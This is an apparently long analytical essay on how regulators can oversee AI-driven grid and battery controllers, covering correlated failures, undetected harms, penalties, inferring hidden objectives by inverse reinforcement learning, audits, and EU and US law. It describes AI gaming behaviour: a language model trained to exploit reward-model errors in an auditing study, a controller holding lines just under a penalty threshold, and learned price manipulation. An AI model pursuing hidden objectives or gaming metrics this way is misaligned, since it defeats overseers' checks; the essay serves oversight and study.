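Solar plants in Texas have shown how a shared trigger can affect many sites at once. On 4 June 2022, a piece of lightning protection failed near Odessa and caused a short circuit, which the grid's equipment cleared within a twentieth of a second. *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update* (Gravois, 2022) reports that 14 solar sites still lost a total of 1,709 megawatts. Conventional plants lost another 851. Nine of the solar sites had also lost output in a similar event in May 2021 (ERCOT, 2022), so a year of operation had not removed the problem.

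These were ordinary inverter controls, and nobody has shown that the sites ran identical software. But NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, describes many of the underlying causes as systemic in *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources*. Batteries may have the same weakness, since a NERC report on faults at battery sites noted that most of the inverters involved came from companies that also make inverters for solar plants. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) counts more than 15,000 megawatts of unexpected losses in major events since 2016, none of which the normal planning studies had predicted.

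Even a single controller's performance may not be independent from one year to the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how failures cluster when a program stays in difficult conditions, or when one error corrupts its internal state and makes the next more likely. They find that a perfect record can sometimes inspire less confidence than one with a few failures. A long run of successes could come from software that rarely switches between working and failing, and has not switched yet. A few isolated failures, each followed by normal operation, make that less plausible.

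Meters keep measuring a controller after a software update, but the old version's clean record may not apply to the new one. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says of self-driving cars that a software update means starting the validation again. With monthly updates, 100 copies of a grid controller would complete only about 8 controller-years per version, even if every copy counted in full. Restarting validation seems too strict for an update that corrects a label on a screen, but about right for a retrained neural network. The regulator also has to find out that an update has happened. *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, from MRO, the body responsible for grid reliability in part of the American Midwest, warns that companies can change inverter settings remotely without the grid operator's knowledge.

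Aviation offers a partial solution. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that nobody can prove in advance that an aircraft type will fly for its whole lifetime without a software failure. Certifiers need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months go well, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. A grid regulator could similarly allow 10 batteries to run a new version before allowing 100. The batteries could still share a fault, but the first such fault would affect at most 200 megawatts.

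### Harm that escapes the meter

Some harm builds up too slowly for anyone to notice. A common engineering rule of thumb is that transformer insulation ages about twice as fast for every 6 °C rise in temperature. A charging program that keeps a transformer 6 °C hotter could therefore reduce its life from 40 years to 20 without ever tripping a switch. By the time the transformer fails, the company that ran the program may no longer exist.

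Random variation can hide even a harm that the regulator measures every year. Suppose customers in a district lose power for an average of 100 minutes a year, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 20 minutes because of the weather. If a new controller adds 5 minutes, the regulator will need 64 years of readings before the increase is twice its standard error. Comparing the district with similar ones nearby would shorten this considerably, since they share much of the same weather.

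Other harms don't show up in the measured quantity. A regulator that measures only CO2 emissions, for example, won't learn which neighbourhoods lose power first. Adding more measures helps, but someone has to think of each one and set a baseline and threshold for it. Customer complaints and interviews with repair crews are a useful supplement because they can reveal problems the regulator didn't think to measure.

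A penalty afterwards is a weak tool against damage that nobody can undo, even when the measurement is perfect. A company might earn an extra $300,000 a year by running a line close to its limit, which adds a 1% yearly chance of a blackout costing $500 million. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so society is much worse off. But if the company owns only $20 million, it can pay no more than that, so its expected penalty is $200,000 a year and taking the risk still earns it $100,000 a year on average. Compulsory insurance would help with the financial problem, provided the insurer can judge the risk, but it could not undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator stopped during the blackout.

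Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about autonomous AI in general, arguing that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing risk. They studied online platforms, data protection, finance and the EU's AI Act, so they offer no evidence from power grids. Their claim also seems too strong for harms such as CO2 emissions, where a year's delay matters little.

A regulator can penalise near misses instead of waiting for disasters. It might count the minutes a line spends above 95% of its limit. Lines could cross that threshold hundreds of times a year, so the regulator would soon have usable statistics. Penalising near misses works only if they have the same causes as real failures. A controller trained on the penalty might also learn to hold every line at 94.9%, which is hardly any safer.

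### What to do after a breach

The mildest response is to cut the owner's payments. The battery keeps running, so the grid loses nothing directly, but the harm continues until somebody changes the software. Payment cuts therefore suit behaviour that does little damage in the meantime.

Suspending a controller from the market stops the harm sooner, but the grid also loses the controller's useful services. For example, a 200-megawatt battery fleet that delivers 600 megawatt-hours every evening, charging from coal and displacing gas, adds about 395 tonnes of CO2 a day at the emission rates and losses used earlier. Suspending it prevents those emissions but leaves the grid 200 megawatts short on an evening when supplies are tight. The regulator can reduce that shortfall by letting the operator call on suspended batteries in an emergency. A ban on signing up new customers is even less disruptive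 because it removes nothing from the grid, but it has the same weakness as California's suspensions once a company stops growing.

Replacing the software with a simple controller keeps more of the benefit. The battery might charge from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. and discharge from 5 to 8 p.m., following rules that anyone can read. It will miss some cheap or clean hours that a better program would catch. The schedule needs staggered starting times so that the batteries don't all switch on at once, and the controller must keep the automatic responses to frequency and voltage. Engineers should test it before it is needed. A regulator that used it in the randomised comparison, instead of leaving those batteries idle, would be testing it every evening.

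Disconnection is the surest way to stop a controller that is endangering equipment, but it can also be the most disruptive to the grid. Cutting off 2,000 megawatts of discharging batteries affects the rest of the grid in the same way as several large power stations failing at once. Gravois reports that when Texas lost 2,560 megawatts in the Odessa event, customers who had agreed to provide emergency reserve automatically cut their demand by 1,116 megawatts. If the batteries are charging, disconnecting them removes demand instead, and the frequency rises. If they help control voltage, the grid also loses that support, and a loss of such support worsened the Iberian blackout.

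Unless the danger is immediate, the operator should reduce a large fleet's power gradually. If 2,000 megawatts are withdrawn over 20 minutes, other plants have to replace 100 megawatts a minute, which they may well manage. The order also has to reach the batteries, and a controller may be misbehaving because its communications have failed. Engineers can fit each battery with a local switch that disconnects it when commands stop arriving. But a telephone network failure could then disconnect every battery in the region at once, unless the switches wait for different lengths of time before opening.

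## Working out a hidden objective from behaviour

After suspending a controller, a regulator has to decide whether to let it operate again. The meter record covers only the prices, weather and tariffs that occurred while the meter was running. The battery's behaviour under next year's tariff will depend on what its controller maximises, which the owner may refuse to say or may not know. It would therefore help if an engineer could infer the objective from the battery's choices, much as economists infer what shoppers value from what they buy.

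### From choices to objectives

Inverse optimisation applies this idea to decisions that come from solving an optimisation problem. It takes the chosen action and the constraints, and looks for costs that would have made that action the best available.

Take the battery that could buy coal power at night and sell it in the evening, earning $31 and adding 0.56 tonnes of CO2. Suppose an engineer assumes that its controller maximises

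```
profit − w · (added CO2)
```

and wants to find w, the implied carbon price. On Monday the battery makes the trade, so w is at most about $55 a tonne. On Tuesday the only available trade would earn $18 and add 0.45 tonnes, and the battery stays idle. If the controller chose correctly, w is at least 18 divided by 0.45, or $40. Two nights have narrowed the carbon price to between $40 and $55.

The same reasoning works for problems with thousands of variables. Suppose the controller minimises the cost w·x subject to the limits Ax ≥ b, and the engineer has observed the action x⁰. The inverse problem is:

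```
find         w and ξ
such that    Aᵀξ = w,   ξ ≥ 0
             w·x⁰ = b·ξ
             ‖w‖ = 1
```

Here ξ contains one multiplier for each limit, which measures how much the cost would rise if that limit became one unit tighter. Any permitted action x costs w·x = ξ·Ax, which is at least ξ·b, the cost of x⁰, so no permitted action is cheaper than x⁰. The last line fixes the scale, because doubling every cost would change no decision, and excludes the useless answer that all costs are zero.

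Liang and Dvorkin (2023), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets*, explain the problems that noisy data causes. Suppose the battery makes a trade on Wednesday that earns $10 and adds 0.5 tonnes of emissions. That implies a carbon price of at most $20, which contradicts Tuesday's behaviour. The cause might be a measurement error, a limit missing from the engineer's model, or a controller that doesn't always choose the best action. The engineer can allow small violations of the conditions above and choose the objective that needs the fewest. This is easy to compute but may converge on a wrong answer however much data there is. The engineer can instead compare the battery's actions with those that each candidate objective would have produced, which is more reliable but much harder to compute.

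Leaving a term out of the assumed objective can cause larger errors than noise. If the controller also counts $20 of battery wear for each trade, Monday's upper limit falls to about $20, as in the earlier example. Tuesday's behaviour then gives no evidence about carbon, because an $18 trade would not have covered the wear. The controller may ignore carbon, but an engineer who forgot about wear would infer that it uses a carbon price of at least $40.

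Inverse reinforcement learning extends the method to controllers whose actions affect their later options. The engineer needs a record of what the controller observed and did, a model of how each action changes the situation, and the discount factor γ. The engineer also has to assume a behavioural model, a rule for how a reward leads to actions. An algorithm then searches for a reward that would have produced the recorded behaviour under that rule.

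The simplest behavioural model is that the controller always takes the best action. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows mistakes but makes expensive ones rare:

```
P(a | s)  is proportional to  exp( β · Q(s, a) )
```

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. The number β sets how reliably the controller picks the better action. Suppose the battery charges on 88% of similar nights and waits on the other 12%. The ratio of these percentages is about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is about 2, so charging is worth about 2/β more than waiting. If β is 0.1 per dollar, the difference is about $20. If the battery had charged every time, the engineer could have concluded that charging was better but not by how much.

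### Recovering power stations' offers

Electricity markets suit inverse optimisation because operators publish so much data. In America, they publish prices and schedules but keep generators' offers confidential. Liang and Dvorkin tried to recover the offers in a simulation of New York State's grid with 1,814 buses, 362 generators and 33 wind farms.

Liang and Dvorkin inferred power stations' offers from station output and local prices. When a station runs between its lowest and highest output, its offer must equal the local price, because the dispatch computer would have raised the output if the offer were lower and cut it if the offer were higher. When a station runs at full output and the price is $50, we know only that its offer was no higher than $50. Liang and Dvorkin therefore combined many hours in which different stations were running at intermediate levels.

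They used 2,136 simulated hours, based on three months of 2018, and gave each generator an offer with ten price steps. The method recovered 44% of the steps, with an average error of 0.88%. It recovered at least one step for 85% of the generators. Another 53 generators were never in the intermediate position, so the prices contained no information about their offers. More than four-fifths of the recovered prices were based on fewer than five hours of data.

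Liang and Dvorkin then generated data with a more realistic scheduling model that limited how fast power stations could change their output, but their inverse method still assumed the simple model. The method recovered 36% of the steps, with an average error of 3.47%. Errors in published prices affected the results more when the method averaged its estimates than when it minimised the sum of absolute errors, which gives less weight to outliers. When Liang and Dvorkin added roughly $100 to 5% of the prices on a small test grid, averaging estimated a $25.45 offer at $29.17, while minimising absolute errors estimated it at $25.56.

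The accuracy is impressive, but the test was favourable. The method was given the start and end of each price step, and the offers stayed close to a stable baseline. A stable baseline is reasonable for a gas plant, whose offer mostly follows its fuel cost. A battery's offer depends on its controller's forecast of later earnings and can change several times in an afternoon. Averaging such offers over three months would hide those changes.

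An offer is also different from an objective, and a regulator that can inspect bids can find the offer without inverse optimisation. Liang and Dvorkin mainly have competitors in mind, who could use the method to bid more profitably. They warn that market operators may need new measures against abuse of market power if the method becomes widespread.

Researchers have also applied inverse methods to other hidden parts of electricity markets. The review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes how Birge and colleagues inferred a market's constraints from its prices. Liang and Dvorkin mention work closer to the battery problem, which estimated how customers change their consumption when prices change. They also cite a study by Risanger and colleagues that tested whether a model of a market dominated by a few companies matched the observed results. A regulator could likewise use inverse methods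 to test a particular suspicion about a controller without trying to recover its whole objective.

### Why several objectives fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell, who formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, recognised that more than one reward usually fits the same behaviour. They described every reward that would fit an observed policy, assuming that the policy was optimal and that the reward depended only on the current state. A reward that is the same in every state makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record of behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can often fit equally well even with infinite data.

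How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked this out for the three most common models. They assumed a finite number of states and actions, exact knowledge of the policy, and a correct behavioural model.

| Assumption about the controller | What its behaviour determines |
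|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | Which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank |
| Boltzmann-rational | How all policies rank in the same environment |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions | How all policies rank in the same environment |

Under the two noisy models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. It includes the shaping terms described earlier, which cancel over a whole run, and changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

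Suppose a controller can sell stored energy at five o'clock or hold it until six, and holding it leads to a price spike half the time. One reward gives 10 for waiting, whatever happens. Another gives 20 for waiting if a spike follows and nothing otherwise. Both give 5 for selling at five. Waiting averages 10 under either reward, so both lead to the same behaviour. Then new batteries join the market, and spikes follow only one time in ten. Waiting still averages 10 under the first reward but only 2 under the second, so a controller with the first would keep waiting and one with the second would sell at five.

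Skalse and Abate proved that if actions lead to outcomes with even slightly different probabilities in a new environment, rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can differ roughly as much as any two rewards can. They proved the same for a change in the discount factor. This is a problem for regulators, who want to know the objective mainly because conditions may change.

A wrong assumption can also lead an engineer to infer a false objective in the original environment. Suppose a battery could buy a megawatt-hour for $20 in the morning and sell what remains for $21.25 in the evening, but stays idle. An engineer who counts the evening revenue in full will conclude that the controller has some other cost, such as wear. If the controller actually multiplies evening revenue by 0.9, the sale is worth only about $19 to it, which is enough to explain why the battery stayed idle. Skalse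 and Abate found that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the model of the environment can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the inferred reward.

These worst cases may involve rewards that no engineer would write. A regulator could consider only weighted sums of a few familiar quantities, such as dollars, tonnes of CO2 and battery cycles. That would probably remove much of the ambiguity, though the regulator could still confuse a carbon objective with a battery-wear objective.

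Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how competently an agent pursues its reward. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. For any reward and any policy, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always producing the same policy. A battery that charges from coal power every night could therefore be pursuing profit competently or pursuing lower emissions very badly. The observer can't tell which from the battery's policy and environment alone, even with perfect knowledge of both, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

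Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour is not enough to identify the objective behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. Reversing the sign of the reward and using a planner that minimises the reversed reward produces exactly the same behaviour and hardly lengthens the program. Some absurd explanations, such as a reward of zero and a planner that contains the policy, are among the shortest. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann support their further claim, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than the absurd ones, with informal arguments, not a proof.

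Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the agent's rationality that observation cannot supply. These are hard to justify for human beings, but some of them can come from engineering documents when the agent is a grid controller. If a regulator knows that the software contains an optimiser, or that the company trained it to increase a reward, the regulator can dismiss the idea that the controller is systematically acting to reduce its reward. This is a good reason to require information about a controller's design even if its reward remains secret.

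Documents don't rule out poor training, however. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching program in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. If a student changes the pit's reward to +5, the agent starts diving into pits because it has not explored enough to learn that reaching the goal is still the best policy. With a pit reward of +20, heading for the pit is the best policy. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but it needs more training in the first and a different reward in the second.

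### Choosing days that separate two objectives

A regulator may only need to know whether a battery's controller puts profit ahead of cutting emissions. Suppose the controller either maximises profit or minimises emissions. On sunny days, both types charge the battery at midday and discharge it in the evening. They behave differently only on the 5% of days when the cheapest hours are not the cleanest. If each day has an independent 5% chance of being one of these, a 30-day audit will miss them all with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The audit would have to last 59 days to bring that below 5%. But if all 18 or so of these days each year fall in winter, a summer audit will miss every one.

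Ordinary days add no evidence, even if perfectly recorded, because both controllers would do the same thing. Suppose each controller makes the other's choice by mistake on one day in ten, and the regulator starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the battery charges in the cheap, dirty hours on one of the unusual days, the odds become 9 to 1 that it maximises profit. A second such day makes them 81 to 1.

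The regulator should therefore choose days on which the best schedule differs between objectives. An engineer can find them by calculating the best schedule under each objective for every day in the meter record. The table compares an ordinary day with one of these test days, with results for each megawatt-hour charged by a battery that returns 85% of its energy. In the evening, the battery sells at $60 per megawatt-hour and displaces an old gas plant that emits 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

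| Day | Charging time | Price ($/MWh) | Marginal rate (t/MWh) | Profit ($) | CO2 change (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 a.m. | 30 | 0.4 | 21 | −0.11 |
| Ordinary | Noon | 5 | 0 | 46 | −0.51 |
| Test | 3 a.m. | 10 | 0.9 | 41 | +0.39 |
| Test | Noon | 25 | 0.4 | 26 | −0.11 |

On the ordinary day, charging at noon is better for both profit and emissions. On the test day, charging at 3 a.m. earns $15 more than charging at noon but leads to 0.5 tonnes more CO2. A battery that charges at 3 a.m. is therefore acting as if CO2 costs less than $30 a tonne, and one that charges at noon is acting as if it costs more. Both choices use one battery cycle, so the cost of wear, which spoiled the earlier estimate, cancels out.

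Other days will have different break-even prices, and the regulator can use them to narrow the range. If it knows only that the implied carbon price lies between zero and $160 a tonne, each well-chosen day can halve the range, and five such days would leave a range $5 wide. This works only if the controller is consistent and the record contains suitable days.

The list of candidate objectives should include some mundane ones. A controller that charges at noon every day, whatever the price, would pass the test above and appear to have a carbon objective. Testing it on a windy night when the cleanest hour is 3 a.m. would show that it still charges at noon. But testing many candidates also produces false alarms, a problem that Shen and colleagues raise about monitoring in general. If a regulator runs 20 tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm on average.

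Shen and colleagues also mention comparing the rewards a learning system was expected to receive with those it receives. A regulator could use this comparison to check its own conclusion about a system's objective. If it believes that a battery's controller maximises profit, it can calculate what a competent profit maximiser would have earned the following month. A persistent shortfall in the battery's earnings would suggest that the objective includes something else or that the controller works badly.

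Choosing days from the past record also makes the test harder to exploit, because the battery has already acted by the time the regulator chooses. An owner might respond by making the battery behave well on every day when profit and emissions conflict, but that is the outcome the regulator wants.

### Audits with access to the software

Meter readings give a regulator less than black-box access, in which an auditor can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that even black-box access is too little. An auditor who can only send queries may miss failures that those queries don't trigger, and has little means of finding what causes a failure. Access to the system's weights and internal calculations allows a more systematic search. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents,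 code and training data.

An experiment with a language model supports their case. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was, in effect, to produce whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models.

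Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. They used searches of the training data, prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and tools that identify patterns in the network's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. Four teams working on one model are also a small sample. Later in 2025, Anthropic tested AI agents as auditors on the same model. A single agent usually failed to find the objective, but combining the findings of many agents improved the success rate.

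Some of these methods would be much less useful on a battery controller. The language model's training data included documents that described the errors in plain English, so an auditor could find those documents with a keyword search. A battery controller's training data consist mostly of prices, forecasts and simulated charging, and an auditor can't question the controller in words. The closest equivalent to those documents would be the code that calculates the reward, which an auditor with access could read directly.

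In other respects, a battery controller is easier to audit than a language model, which accepts almost any text. The controller in the earlier example, which was meant to charge the battery from wind, had only four inputs. An auditor could choose ten values for each input, try all 10,000 combinations in a simulator, and see whether the battery charges differently when the wind forecast changes and the price does not. A controller that also receives price forecasts for the next 288 five-minute intervals has too many combinations to try, so the auditor would again have to choose cases in which the suspected objectives lead to different actions.

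## What the law requires at the end of 2026

An auditor can read a controller's reward code only if the owner agrees or a law requires the owner to allow it. Few laws do, and those that come closest were written to prevent accidents and market fraud.

The 200-megawatt battery fleet from the discussion of penalties is a good test of these laws. It charges on coal power and displaces gas power, which adds about 395 tonnes of CO2 a day. But it doesn't overload the grid or involve any deception, and it operates as its owner wants. The AI, reliability and market rules of the European Union, the United States and Great Britain would probably not restrict it.

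### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a grid controller

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that runs part of a grid is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is intended as a safety component.

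EU lawmakers clarified the definition of a safety component in July 2026, in amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

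On its wording alone, the definition should cover a program that dispatches every power station in a country without human approval. The owner could call this performance optimisation because the program minimises cost, but the dispatch problem also includes line limits and reserve requirements, which are there to prevent overloads and blackouts. A malfunction could also cut off power to hospitals.

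The Act also applies only if the controller is an AI system. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning clearly is one, but an ordinary dispatch optimiser may not be, because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude established methods of mathematical optimisation. The Digital Omnibus makes this less clear, since its list of AI types for certification bodies includes systems based on search and optimisation. If the 2025 guidelines are right, a company could pursue the same secret objective with a conventional optimiser and have no duties under the Act.

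Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, casts doubt on whether even the learned dispatcher counts as a safety component. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure but are not necessary for the system to function. A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can run without one, but a dispatcher doesn't because a grid cannot run without dispatch. Read literally, the recital would exempt a controller because the grid depends on it completely, which is an odd result for a law about risk. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so the definition in the articles should prevail if the two conflict.

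The European Commission has so far preferred a narrow reading in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation in May. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft lists six safety functions, such as detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, limiting that harm, and supervising another system that performs a safety function. It excludes systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost without directly protecting anything. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, had asked for a similar limit, with the category covering only AI that directly affects safety components and leaving out supportive algorithms.

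The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that an AI system is more likely to be high-risk if it acts without human approval. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. By analogy, a controller that opens switches or changes the output of power stations should be high-risk too. But none of the electricity examples describes such a controller. Most describe software that forecasts or advises, which the Commission usually does not class as high-risk. It excludes supervised forecasts of grid imbalances even though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability.

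Two of the examples are hard to reconcile because an engineer could easily describe the same product as either one. A system that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if its purpose is to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but not if its purpose is to find anomalies for a human operator to check.

The exemptions for advice also depend on operators really checking it. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will eventually approve whatever an AI suggests without using their own judgement. The AI's suggestions would then be decisions in practice, but the law would still treat them as advice.

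The safety filters described earlier are a sensible precaution, but they could also help take the neural network, which contains the hidden objective, out of the regulated category. The Commission excludes demand-forecasting software from that category because other systems handle the core safety functions. A company that puts a conventional filter between its neural network and the grid could make the same argument.

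Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if the organisation using it is also a "critical entity", a status national governments assign under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same controller could be high-risk at a national grid operator and unregulated at a small battery company. According to McCann FitzGerald, users need not tell suppliers of their designation, and can instead ask for compliance with the high-risk rules in their purchasing documents. A supplier may therefore not know why a customer wants compliance.

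The guidelines were still a draft in September. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A learned controller running a national grid would probably count as high-risk, and a program trading with one battery probably would not. A program controlling thousands of megawatts of batteries is harder to classify, since its failure could endanger people even if its only purpose is profit.

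None of these readings makes the coal-charging fleet high-risk because of its emissions. The definition depends on what a system protects or what would happen if it failed, and this fleet causes its emissions by working properly. If the fleet were high-risk because of its size, the Act would require its provider to control the danger of a malfunction but might not require it to reduce the 395 tonnes of daily emissions.

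### What the provider of a high-risk controller must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that builds its own controller is both provider and user. The requirements are mainly rules about design. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping, among others. The Act also requires human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

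The most important requirement for hidden objectives is in Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe what the system is designed to optimise for, how much its various parameters matter, and the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. If a battery controller's reward includes profit but not carbon emissions, an honest description would have to say so. The documentation is for the authorities, who must keep trade secrets confidential, so someone living near the battery would not see it.

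Providers must test a system before selling it or putting it into service, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. For infrastructure, the provider carries out the official conformity assessment itself. A provider could choose excellent tests for overloads and never calculate the change in emissions. The Act's risk management rules require providers to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The argument that environmental protection is one of those rights, because Article 1 mentions it alongside them, would be a weak basis for regulating a battery's charging hours.

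The Act gives the public less protection against infrastructure AI than against other high-risk systems. Providers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the public part of the EU database. Public bodies that use them don't have to assess their effect on fundamental rights. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI decisions that significantly affect them, but this right doesn't cover infrastructure AI. If an AI system restored power to warehouses before nursing homes, the residents could not use the right to find out why.

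The Act also contains some behaviour regulation. Its post-market monitoring rules require providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. This monitoring could be very useful to an energy regulator if the plan included charging times and marginal emissions, but a provider only has to monitor compliance with the Act, which sets no limit on emissions.

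Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A serious incident includes any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to the environment. This is the closest the Act comes to covering the coal-charging fleet, which would add about 144,000 tonnes of CO2 over a year. But each night's charging is ordinary operation, and it would be difficult to say on which day the incident happened. A toxic leak caused by a controller would fit the definition much better. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need only report breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, so the environmental part may not apply to some energy companies.

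None of this applies to grid controllers yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the updated European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so the duties will start whether or not the other standards are ready.

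Controllers already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If they are intended for use by public authorities, the provider and the user must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500 says the exemption is judged by type and model, so a company could apparently keep selling an old model after the deadline if it left the design alone. This creates an incentive to install controllers before December 2027 and avoid redesigning them. The transitional rule doesn't specify whether retraining a learned controller is a significant change in design. Retraining can change a neural network's behaviour considerably while its architecture and stated purpose stay the same.

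### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

Battery operators that trade electricity in Europe already have to comply with another law, the Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT), which bans insider trading and market manipulation in energy. A 2024 revision added Article 5a on algorithmic trading, which applies when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Most autonomous bidding programs fit that description, whether they use a neural network or a few hand-written rules.

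A company that uses algorithmic trading must have controls that keep its orders within suitable limits and prevent erroneous ones. It must also test its systems fully, monitor them and plan for their failure. It has to notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, that it trades this way. The regulator can then ask for a description of the trading strategies, the system's parameters and limits, its main compliance controls and details of its tests.

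This significant power over secret software has applied since 2024. A regulator that wanted to know whether a battery maximises trading profit could ask the company. The answer might not be enough, because a company can describe its strategy truthfully in a sentence and leave out the weight it puts on battery wear. But the regulator could compare the description with the battery's trades on days when different objectives would lead to different trades.

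REMIT's ban on manipulation regulates behaviour. Among other things, it covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Because the definition partly depends on an order's likely effect, a regulator may be able to act even if nobody at the company intended to mislead. If a learned program raised the evening price by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone accepted, the company could hardly excuse itself by saying that the program had worked this out alone.

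The coal-charging fleet would comply with REMIT. It buys power at night to charge and sells it in the evening because the price is higher. Those trades give accurate signals about the fleet's demand and supply, and their legality under REMIT doesn't depend on which fuel generated the power. Article 5a also doesn't cover a battery that only reduces a shop's own bill and never trades in the wholesale market.

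### Reliability and manipulation rules in the United States

American federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk category. The main safety rules for the grid are the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces. They apply to companies that own, operate or use the bulk power system, which is broadly the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. A single home battery is far too small to be covered.

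Many of these standards regulate behaviour. A transmission operator may not exceed certain critical limits for longer than the time set for each limit, which is never more than 30 minutes. A balancing operator must not let its area's imbalance stay outside a limit, which varies with the grid's frequency, for more than 30 consecutive minutes. An inspector can check compliance with both rules from measurements, without knowing whether a person or a neural network was in control.

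Mondaq treats it as an open question whether a violation caused by AI brings the same penalties as one caused by a person. A rule that sets a limit in minutes seems to leave little room for a difference. NERC can penalise both intentional and unintentional violations. When it sets a penalty, it considers the company's past record and compliance programme, whether the company reported the problem itself, and whether managers were involved in an intentional violation or tried to conceal one. For the same violation, a company that carefully supervised its controller would therefore probably pay less than one that ignored it.

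Another NERC standard requires certified operators in critical real-time control-room positions. A large network therefore could not legally run without human operators, but the standard does not require them to approve each action. NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to control access to important systems, look for vulnerabilities and manage changes. Mondaq warns that companies may find this difficult with an AI model that changes often or runs with little human oversight. Documented changes would help a regulator see when a controller's earlier record might no longer apply.

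NERC has also published papers on AI in real-time operations, but these are advice, and it can't penalise a company for ignoring them. It also couldn't easily add a carbon limit to its standards, because federal law defines reliable operation as keeping equipment within its thermal, voltage and stability limits so that a disturbance does not cause cascading failures. The coal-charging fleet could therefore meet every standard for decades.

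FERC's rule against market manipulation prohibits companies from using fraud, deceit or misleading statements in connection with electricity sales and transmission under FERC's jurisdiction. Most wholesale electricity sales in Texas are outside that jurisdiction, and the state's commission polices manipulation there.

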